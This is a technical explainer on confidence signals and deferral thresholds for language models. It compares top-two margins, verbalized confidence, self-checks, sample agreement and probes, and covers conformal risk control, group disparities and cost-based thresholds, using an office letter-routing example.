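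### Later tests

Kumaran's follow-up covered eight models, four of which reasoned at length before answering. Each model answered a question, rated its confidence in that answer, and then decided in a separate prompt whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well each confidence score predicted abstention and correctness. Verbalized confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Calibrated confidence predicted both about equally well in the models that did not reason first.

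Verbalized confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it reflected only the chance of being right. If a model abstains whenever its rating is low, the rating predicts its abstentions well, but some confident answers are still wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbalized confidence that calibrated confidence could explain. In the four models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that verbalized confidence mostly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer. The design may exaggerate this somewhat, since the prompts for the rating and the decision both show the model its own earlier answer.

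In the follow-up, Kumaran also repeated the steering test in Gemma 4 31B and addressed one objection to the first version. Kumaran built the vectors from activations recorded before any prompt mentioned abstaining, then removed from the verbalized-confidence direction the part it shared with the calibrated one. Pushing toward low confidence along the remaining direction still raised abstention. Pushing toward high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model rarely abstained to begin with. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate, so the original experiment could not have shown which kind of confidence it was changing.

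Other research supports a limited version of the claim. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game in which models either answer a question or delegate it. Earlier signs of uncertainty predicted most models' choices, even after controls for surface features of the questions, but the ability was weak and depended on context. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about videos. Steering toward abstention raised abstention on control questions from 0% to only 1% under a standard prompt, but from 11% to 54% under a guided one. Only one family of models showed this dependence on the prompt. If it also holds for text, the large swing in Gemma 3 may be partly due to a prompt that urged caution.

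Every model in the follow-up abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the difference ranged from only 3 to 26 percentage points. The activations of Gemma 4 suggest why the difference was small. Just after the model had given its answer, a probe could predict whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions. An office that trained a probe on the model's own abstentions could therefore predict them well, but many of them would follow right answers. To catch wrong answers, it would have to train the probe on cases with known outcomes and accept less reliable predictions.

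## Margins compared with stated confidence, self-checks and probes

When a model scores a list of options, software can compute the top-two margin from those scores alone. The other common signals need extra text, extra runs, labeled cases or deeper access to the model, so they are worth using only if they predict errors better.

| Signal | What goes in | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
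| Top-two margin | Scores of the two leading options | None | Token probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | A request for a rating, with the question and answer | A few tokens | Text |
| Self-check | The question and a proposed answer, which the model judges true or false | One short pass | Token probabilities, or text if the check is repeated |
| Agreement among samples | The same question several times | One full answer per sample | Text |
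| Probe | Activations | Labeled cases beforehand, then almost nothing | Activations |

An office that rents a model may receive only text. It can use verbalized confidence, agreement, or a self-check in which the model replies in words. If the provider also returns log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, the office can calculate the top-two margin by subtracting the second-highest from the highest. The answer-abstain margin may still be unavailable, because "Unfortunately" may not be among those tokens. What a provider returns can differ between models and change over time, so the office has to check for the model it plans to use.

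Most published comparisons use maximum softmax probability, sequence probability or entropy as the output score. Of the tests below, only Phalod's include a result for a top-two margin.

### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On questions where these ratings were close to useless, probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, and logit entropy also did much better than the ratings. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities.

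A model's confidence rating also depends on how the prompt asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares three formats in five small Qwen models: a number, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering made sense if the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The rank correlations between formats were only 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions.

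These formats differ a good deal, but smaller changes also affect the ratings. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate the same answers again with equivalent prompts. The ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which changed 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8. Software sometimes cannot extract a rating at all. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), it could extract one from GPT-4.1-mini's replies for only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems.

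Verbalized confidence can still work well. On 100 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for their two models. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different answers could change these figures noticeably.

### A second pass to check the answer

In a self-check, the model sees the question again with its proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes the score from two logits, after combining variant spellings of each word:

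self-check score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(logit of "True" − logit of "False"))

With only two options, ranking cases by this score is the same as ranking them by the margin between "True" and "False". The top-two margin measures whether billing fits a letter better than contracts does, but here the office's model would judge whether billing is right for the letter. In principle, it could therefore reject billing for a job application that no department handles.

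Phalod tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models scored each option by the log-probabilities of its tokens, either averaged or summed, and softmax turned these scores into probabilities. The results for Qwen-7B were:

| Signal | ARC, AUROC | ARC, AURC | ARC, error at 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, AUROC | TruthfulQA, AURC | TruthfulQA, error at 80% coverage |
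|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, averaged scores | 0.555 | 0.364 | 36.9% | 0.593 | 0.416 | 44.4% |
| Top-two margin, averaged scores | 0.585 | 0.348 | – | 0.640 | 0.386 | – |
| Self-check | 0.886 | 0.143 | 27.1% | 0.667 | 0.371 | 39.5% |
| Top probability, summed scores | 0.753 | 0.154 | 23.5% | 0.742 | 0.266 | 37.5% |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check ranked answers far better than the margin did. Summed scores ranked answers less well than the self-check but had a lower error rate at 80% coverage, 23.5% compared with 27.1%. This is possible because summing the scores also changed which answers were selected. The self-check was applied to the answers selected by averaged scores, which were right 60.2% of the time. Deferring 20 of every hundred questions can remove at most 20 of the roughly 40 errors, so even a perfect ranking of those answers would leave an error rate of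 24.8%. The self-check came close to that limit, while the error rate for summed scores was below it and must partly reflect better answers. A self-check of the answers selected by summed scores might do better than either.

The comparison also puts the margin at a disadvantage. Phalod computed it from the averaged scores, which ranked answers poorly, and as a gap between probabilities instead of logits. Using the summed scores would make the comparison fairer.

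The self-check was much less reliable on TruthfulQA. With the default wording, the margin had a higher AUROC than the self-check in four of the five models. TinyLlama's self-check had an AUROC of 0.363, so it tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, changing the opening sentence of the prompt raised the self-check's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod suggests that self-checks may detect reasoning errors but miss a false belief, because the model relies on the same belief when checking. This remains a guess because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

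Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher for the model's own reply, by 16 points on a true-or-false check and by 27 points when the model chose a verbal label. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced calibration error. But the researchers asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would reduce that error. The test doesn't show that presenting answers as the user's helps software pick out the wrong ones.

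### Agreement among samples

Agreement is the share of samples that match the leading answer. Like semantic entropy, it fails when the model repeats a mistake.

In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, scores based on three additional samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, well below those of verbalized confidence. For one model, all three samples supported the wrong answer in four of its nine errors. These four errors got the highest possible score, so right answers could at best tie with them, which limits that model's AUROC to 1 − 0.5 × 4/9 ≈ 0.78.

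Agreement between samples did better in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, with about twice the resolution of verbalized confidence. On the 842 questions that had all three signals, the probe fell between the two, with about four-fifths of agreement's resolution. The probe was at a disadvantage because it was trained to predict whether the samples would disagree, not whether the answer was right.

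The two studies differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. One used three samples per question and models that answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, while the other used ten samples and models that were right only 28% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared the two signals on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement correlated more strongly with correctness, but verbalized confidence had the better AURC (0.30 against 0.44), and the uncertainty ranges were too wide to show which signal was better.

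### Probes

A trained probe adds almost no computing time. In Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *The ACUTE Protocol*, one model took an average of 15.75 seconds to write a tool call, and the probe took 0.00007 seconds to score it. The main requirements are labeled cases for training the probe and access to the model's activations.

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) trained probes on how an answer forms across layers. They treated the running sum of the MLP outputs as a path and described it with features such as the size of each step, whether successive steps point the same way, and how directly the path leads to its end. Their probe used these features both alone and multiplied by maximum softmax probability.

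One study tested nine models on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions, with a separate probe for each pair of model and question set. The probe had a lower AURC than maximum softmax probability in 41 of the 45 pairs, and the median improvement was 0.033. The average improvement was 0.168 on questions about document summaries but only 0.003 on reading comprehension, where maximum softmax probability already worked well.

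One example suggests that the top-two margin would not always have closed the gap. Qwen2.5-14B gave a right answer and a wrong answer, each with a maximum softmax probability of about 0.97, but their paths through the layers looked different. With four options, the runner-up must have a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, so both margins lie between 3.5 and 4.6. The margin can vary more at lower probabilities, and the researchers did not report how well it worked in those cases.

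Subramani and colleagues tested a different design, in which a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) predicts whether an output is right from the activations and the output's probability. They judged it by the value of the decisions it leads to. If u is the confidence a user requires before trusting an output, the measure is:

EURO(u) = [(1 − u) × right outputs trusted + u × wrong outputs withheld] ÷ the same sum for a perfect estimator

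Averaging this over all values of u gives a score between 0 and 1. The scale needs care, because for a model that is right half the time, a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75. The averages for six models were:

| Task | Raw output probability | Recalibrated output probability | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tool calls | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
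| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Much of the improvement over raw probabilities comes from recalibration, which doesn't require activations. The probes added 0.04 on multiple-choice questions, 0.10 on tool calls and 0.01 on summaries. On tool calls with Gemma 3 12B, most versions of the probe did better with 25 labeled examples than two recalibration methods did with 1,000. The comparison leaves out verbalized confidence and the top-two margin, although the margin would have been easy to compute for the multiple-choice answers, which were single tokens.

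A probe's advantage over a signal that takes less compute can shrink when that signal also gets some training. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote physics problems with details that cannot affect the answer. In one, Qwen2.5-7B calculated an object's kinetic energy correctly whether the laboratory floor measured 10 or 80 square meters, but the probability it assigned to the correct answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the two versions. A system with a fixed threshold on output probability could defer one version to a human and accept the model's answer to the other.

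The researchers trained a probe to predict which problems would cause such drops. Its AUROC was 0.760, against 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the problem. A classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727. The 95% interval for the 0.033 difference between this classifier and the probe ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the test did not show that either was better. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the entropy classifier missed 64% of the sensitive problems and the probe missed 71%. Both predicted sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than correctness, and the paper reports no result for the top-two margin.

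### After the model has reasoned

Suppose the office asks its model to reason in writing before it names a department. If the reasoning ends with "so this is a billing matter", the model will almost certainly answer "billing". The margin at that point mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and the reasoning may be wrong.

The probability of billing for a letter, over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write, is:

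P(billing | letter) = sum over r of P(r | letter) × P(billing | letter, r)

Suppose six out of ten reasoning texts lead to billing and four lead to contracts, each with a final probability of 0.99. If the other department gets the remaining 0.01, the margin is 4.6 every time. The uncertainty is in which reasoning text the model writes, and repeated sampling can reveal it because billing wins only 60% of the time.

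In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. Scores based on the answer's token probabilities often ranked answers best without written reasoning, but reasoning made these rankings worse, even when accuracy improved. In one example, the model wrongly measured a 2-inch object as 3 inches long both with and without reasoning, but its confidence rose sharply as the reasoning approached the wrong answer. Scores based on agreement among ten samples held up with reasoning and often improved. Confidence was lower on average when reasoning was longer, so length does not explain the inflated confidence.

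Welch and colleagues did not test the top-two margin, but the same process should inflate it. The margin has more room to grow than a probability. With two options, a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles the margin from 4.6 to 9.2. This wider range avoids ties, but the increase in the margin may still come from the reasoning text.

Reading the margin earlier is not a simple fix. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks a model's confidence in its eventual answer through each step of its reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence was mostly near either its level without reasoning or its final level. The jump between the two came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning text, depending on the questions, and often after only 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model. A margin read before the jump would reflect little of the reasoning that follows, and one read after it would already be inflated.

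Davidov and colleagues used a trained probe to cut off unpromising reasoning. The probe updates its estimate at every token, so it can use the intermediate steps. On olympiad problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time without abstention. When it answered only a tenth of the problems, its accuracy was 64% with this method and 34% with the baselines, which included decisions made before the reasoning began. For a Qwen model, the corresponding figures were 91% and 75%. These results support reading activations during reasoning, but none of these studies tested a margin in the same way.

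### After post-training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this further training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 3.7 points on average, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of the option probabilities rose by 13.1 points. Adding the usual chat format raised the ECE by another 2.7 points. For Gemma 3 4B, the two changes together raised the ECE from 0.062 to 0.421.

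Calibration can worsen while the ranking stays the same, so this does not show that margins became less useful for deferral. Finding out whether the ranking worsened would require a separate test.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with other output signals in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained three models on factual question answering, which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. For the two Qwen models, most changes in AUROC were modest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs of log-probability, self-checks and semantic entropy often fell substantially. Probes held up better because the researchers retrained the probes on the new activations. AURC still improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and signal, since higher accuracy often made up for worse ranking.

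The main purpose of the study was to compare a threshold on confidence with training a model to abstain. Because a trained model abstains at its own rate, the researchers adjusted the threshold to give the same coverage. They then separated two ways of reducing errors:

selective risk = (original errors − net corrections − original errors withheld) ÷ cases answered

For example, suppose a model misdirects 30 of 100 letters. Training corrects five more letters than it spoils, and the system withholds 20 letters, 12 of which the original model would have misdirected. The selective risk is then (30 − 5 − 12) ÷ 80 ≈ 16%.

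TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones but not abstentions, was about as good as semantic entropy at selecting which questions to abstain on. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy and only 59.5% for average log-probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers.

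Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. Selective risk was 1.5 points lower on average than with TruthRL, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where risk was about 5 points lower; for the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher on average. Compared with two other abstention-training methods, the probe lowered selective risk by an average of 8.1 and 9.4 points. An operator can also adjust coverage after training by moving the probe's threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. The study did not test a top-two margin.

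### Training models to state their confidence

Other training methods try to improve the confidence signal itself. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched how often its own sampled answers agreed. If this worked, one short rating could replace many runs, but it would still miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. The preregistered version failed, and the researchers got the method to work only by changing it after seeing that result, so the successful version needs a new test.

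*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines how a model's output changes when it learns to state its confidence. The change per token was largest in the digits of the rating, but most of the total change was in the much longer reasoning text. According to the paper, this does not make the rating a true probability of being right.

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a model's own token-level confidence as a training reward and reports better-calibrated answers. This needs no human labels, but it could also reward confident mistakes. The AURC-based reward of Luo and colleagues suits deferral better because it directly rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones.

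### Combining signals

In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, verbalized and calibrated confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so combining signals could help if each one catches errors the others miss. Combining signals that need only text has not clearly helped. Meyer and colleagues found no statistically reliable benefit from a fixed mix of verbalized confidence and agreement. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, averaging the ranks from three signals gave the best calibration, but the differences were within wide uncertainty ranges.

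Adding activations to output signals looks more promising, although the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Mishra and colleagues combined nine measurements that did not use activations and got an AUROC of 0.705. Adding activations raised it to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 (interval −0.001 to 0.137). But the combination without activations did worse than entropy alone, and the full combination beat their best single signal, a probe for correctness with an AUROC of 0.766, by only 0.006.

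The clearest gains come from Eusebi and colleagues. Their published results for the two smaller Llama models allow the full probe, which combines maximum softmax probability with path features, to be compared with each of these alone. The full probe beat the better of the two on all five question sets for both models. It lowered AURC by 0.003 to 0.033, with an average of 0.015, which means that the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

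In five of these ten cases, a better probe helped more than combining signals did. That probe used the full activations, without maximum softmax probability. The largest difference in AURC was 0.113, on the questions about document summaries.

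## Setting the threshold

To turn a margin into a decision, an office needs to know how often the model is right at that margin, and how much an error costs compared with a review by the clerk. It can estimate the first from past letters whose correct department it knows. Logistic regression with the margin m as its only input gives:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × m + b))

The fitting software chooses the a and b that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. Suppose it returns a = 1.2 and b = −0.5. A letter with a margin of 0.1 then has a 41% chance of going to the right department, and one with a margin of 3.8 has a 98% chance. As long as a is positive, ranking the letters by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by margin.

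The fitted curve always approaches 100% as the margin grows, but the model's actual accuracy may level off below that. If one in twenty letters with wide margins is a job application that no department handles, the model can be right on at most 95% of those letters. The office should therefore compare the fitted probabilities with observed results, especially near the cut-off.

### The cost of an error

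Deferring a letter costs one review. Answering it costs nothing if the answer is right and the price of an error if it is wrong, so the average cost is (1 − P) × cost of an error. Deferring is cheaper when:

cost of review < (1 − P) × cost of an error

P < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost if P is accurate. Like Chow's rule, the threshold depends only on how bad an error is relative to a deferral. The proof assumes the reviewer is always right and always has time.

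If an error costs as much as four reviews, the cut-off is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. Solving the logistic formula for m gives the margin at which P reaches 75%:

m = (log(0.75 ÷ 0.25) − b) ÷ a = (1.10 + 0.5) ÷ 1.2 = 1.33

When a letter has a margin of 1.41, the model's answer has a 77% chance of being right. The expected loss from answering is 0.93 reviews, slightly less than the one review needed if the model defers. At a margin of 0.1, the expected loss from answering would be 2.4 reviews, so the letter goes to the clerk. If an error were as bad as 20 reviews instead of four, the model would answer only when it had at least a 95% chance of being right, which corresponds to a margin of at least 2.87.

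Errors in P shift the threshold. If every estimate is 10 points too high, the office defers only letters whose true chance is below 65%. Those between 65% and 75% go out automatically, with an average loss equal to 1.0 to 1.4 reviews each, whereas deferring them would take one review each. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of such a bias in either direction.

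### A ceiling on accuracy

Many organizations find it hard to put a price on an error and set a target error rate instead. Simple arithmetic can rule out some targets before anyone looks for a threshold. Let p be the model's accuracy on all cases and c its coverage. The right answers among the answered cases cannot outnumber all the right answers the model has, so:

accuracy on answered cases × c ≤ p

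accuracy on answered cases ≤ p ÷ c

If a model is right on 30% of all cases and defers half of them to humans, it can be right on at most 60% of the cases it answers, whether the deferral score is based on a margin, a probe or anything else. It reaches 60% only if every case it would get right is among those it answers.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, states the same limit as a minimum share of cases to defer:

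share deferred ≥ (overall error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

In Kotte's tests, a 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in news text. To get the error rate down to 10% on the cases it kept, it would have to defer at least 15.6% of them all. A 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate would have to defer at least 35.6%. On one set of factual questions, five models had an average error rate of about 80%, so people would have to answer at least 78% of the questions to meet the same target.

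When answers are either right or wrong, a perfect ranking would reach this minimum. Any further deferral comes from errors in the ranking or from caution about a small sample.

### Allowing for a small sample

An office that picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate in its sample will often miss its target, as Brom's repeated draws showed. A safer rule uses an upper bound on the true error rate. For k errors in n answered cases, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is δ, a small probability. With δ at 5%, if one of seven answered letters has an error, the observed error rate is 14% but the bound is 52%. Even with no errors, the office needs at least 29 answered letters to get the bound below 10%.

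In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this bound to neural networks, using maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. Their method finds a threshold by binary search. Each test has some chance of passing a bad threshold, so they divide δ by the number of tests. With about 5,000 labeled images, a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.1%, an image classifier answered 78.6% of a separate test set and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

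Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, published a similar rule for language models in July 2026. Applied to margins, the version covered by their proof works as follows:

1. Choose K candidate thresholds before looking at the labeled cases.
2. For each threshold, count the labeled cases the model would answer and the errors among them.
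3. Compute the upper bound on the error rate, using δ ÷ K in place of δ.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is at or below the target, use the one that answers the most cases. If there is none, defer everything.

Suppose the office has 500 labeled letters, five candidate thresholds, a target of 10% and δ = 5%. Each bound then uses 1%:

| Answer if the margin is above | Letters answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
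|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 300 | 11 | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| 0 | 500 | 80 | 16.0% | 20.2% |

The office chooses a threshold of 2 and defers 40% of its letters. A threshold of 1 would defer only 20%, and its observed error rate is below the target, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. The ceiling on coverage is 0.84 ÷ 0.90 = 93%. The rule uses the margin only to rank letters, so the guarantee holds even if the fitted a and b are wrong.

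### What "with high probability" covers

The 5% in this example refers to the draw of the labeled letters. If many offices each drew 500 letters from the same source and followed the four steps, at most 5% of them would get a threshold whose true error rate is above 10%. An office cannot tell whether it is in that group, and the guarantee no longer holds if later letters come from a different source.

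It also does not limit the errors on a given day. With a true error rate of 8% and 50 automatic answers a day, more than 10% of the answers would be wrong on about one day in five.

Offices that find no acceptable threshold count as successes, because they send out no wrong answers. Among those that do find one, more than 5% may therefore miss the target. Something similar may have happened in Dong and Shinnou's tests, which ranked answers by semantic entropy. With a target error rate of 5%, the method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%.

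In their tests, Dong and Shinnou also departed from the proof by trying every score in the sample as a threshold and using the full δ each time. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which tries thresholds in a set order and does not require dividing δ. But that method has to stop at the first failure. Kotte's version does so, while Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm keeps going.

Average error rates were below the target in nearly all of Dong and Shinnou's tests. Llama-3.1-8B had an overall error rate of 27.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With a 10% target and the exact bound, it answered 60.8% of the questions with an average error rate of 9.0%. It could have answered 81% if its scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. With Hoeffding's bound, which is simpler and looser, it answered 55.1%. Vicuna-7B was wrong 41% of the time, and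 the exact bound gave no threshold in 66 of 100 splits, although a perfect ranking would have let it answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The scores included a version of the token margin. Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 combinations, and the best of three methods certified one in 80. Kotte attributes most failures at a 10% target to overall error rates far above 10%, which a better bound can't fix.

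### Errors among answered cases and errors overall

A target of 10% can also mean that at most 10% of all letters receive a wrong automatic answer. This rate is the selective risk multiplied by coverage. With a threshold of 1 in the table, the model answers 32 of the 500 letters wrongly, which is 6.4% of all letters but 8.0% of those it answers. The difference can be much larger. A model that answers only a tenth of the letters and gets half of those wrong has an overall rate of 5%, but anyone who receives an automatic answer has a 50% chance of getting a wrong one.

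The overall rate is easier to control because raising the threshold can never increase it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general method for losses that change in only one direction. Applied here, it selects the lowest threshold that satisfies:

(wrong answers sent out + 1) ÷ (labeled cases + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 allows for the next letter being an error. For the office, a threshold of 1 gives 33 ÷ 501 = 6.6% and a threshold of 0 gives 81 ÷ 501 = 16.2%, so it would choose 1 from the list. The method guarantees that the error rate, averaged over possible labeled samples and new letters, is at most 10%. Some samples will lead to thresholds with error rates above that target.

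This method doesn't control the selective risk, which can rise or fall as the threshold moves, as it did in the earlier table of ten cases. Angelopoulos (2026) extended the method to such risks in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. The guarantee then includes an extra term, which makes it weaker the further the chosen threshold would move in the ranking if one labeled case were removed.

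Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that a small extra term can allow much more error among the answered cases, because the term is divided by coverage. At 20% coverage, an extra term of one percentage point allows five points of additional error. They also constructed an exact counterexample to an earlier rule that took the loosest threshold satisfying a condition on the sample. With 25 labeled cases and a target of 20%, the rule's error rate was 20.8%, which proves that the rule does not guarantee the target in general.

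Their own method starts from a threshold certified on separate data and then loosens it by a limited number of cases. With a target error rate of 20% on the everyday-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-32B answered 67.3% of them at the certified threshold and 77.5% after loosening. Its error rate was 7.8%. The earlier rule answered nearly every question with an error rate of 16.0%, still below the target, so in this case the guarantee led to many unnecessary deferrals.

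The method's guarantee also holds only on average over possible labeled samples. The office needs a guarantee for the particular threshold it chooses. An older approach, Learn then Test, provides one that holds with high probability, and it let the model answer more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons.

### One threshold for different groups

An office that meets its overall target may still misdirect a far larger share of its handwritten letters than of its other letters. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that a single threshold could widen such differences. They tested models on five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Patients treated for this condition often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss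 untreated patients.

As the models deferred more cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the group where it was lowest rose less or fell. One model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On a task about hair color in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

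Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed confidence, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. With two options, its size is half the top-two margin, so the analysis also applies to margins. A threshold removes the cases near zero and leaves each group's confident answers, both right and wrong.

Suppose the signed margins of typed letters follow a bell curve centered on 2, those of handwritten letters follow one centered on −0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 2. One letter in ten is handwritten. Answering only letters with margins above 2 has these effects:

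| Letters | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 84% | 96% |
| Handwritten | 40% | 32% |
| All | 80% | 91% |

For symmetric curves like these, Jones and colleagues proved that raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below. They also trained models to minimize loss on the worst-performing group. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any deferral, and applying thresholds then helped every group. The method requires group labels during training, which developers may not have.

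Another response is to set a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, divided science questions into easy, medium and hard ones according to the model's own confidence. They set thresholds using equal numbers of each, with a target error rate of 10%, then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in 47% of 500 trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it never did so with separate thresholds.

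The test may have exaggerated the problem because it used the same score to define the groups and set the threshold. When another model's confidence defined difficulty, the single threshold failed in 31% and 36% of trials, and the separate thresholds failed in 2%. These groups are levels of difficulty, so the results don't show how well the method would work for groups of people or kinds of letter.

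Salem and colleagues' full method divides δ by the number of groups, so that one guarantee covers them all. If a case doesn't pass its own group's threshold, the software tries the threshold of a broader group. On test data with the original mix of questions, coverage fell from 84.9% with a single threshold to 47.8% with the full method for Qwen, and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. With five groups and δ = 5%, the office also can't certify a 10% error rate for a group with fewer than 44 answered cases, even if all the answers are correct.

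Using the margin instead of maximum softmax probability made little difference in these experiments. With a single threshold for all questions, Qwen answered 84.1% of them using a margin between the options and 84.9% using maximum softmax probability, with an error rate of 7.0% in both cases. With either score, the error rate exceeded the target in more than 10% of trials even when the mix of questions stayed the same, although δ was 5%. One likely reason is that the software tried 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them. Random variation in the test sets would also cause some failures.

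### Leaving the threshold to the model

An office could instead tell a language model what errors and reviews cost and let it decide when to defer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four main tasks, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether readers would call comments toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. After each prediction, the model saw its own answer and either acted on it or passed the case to a person.

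In most tests, the prompt included an accuracy figure for similar cases, such as the share of applicants with high credit scores who received a loan. This allowed the researchers to separate a model's willingness to defer from its belief about its own accuracy. They fitted a straight line to each model's deferral rate at different accuracies and took the point where it crossed 50% as the implicit threshold. By the cost rule, each threshold below 100% is the right one for a particular cost of an error:

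| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

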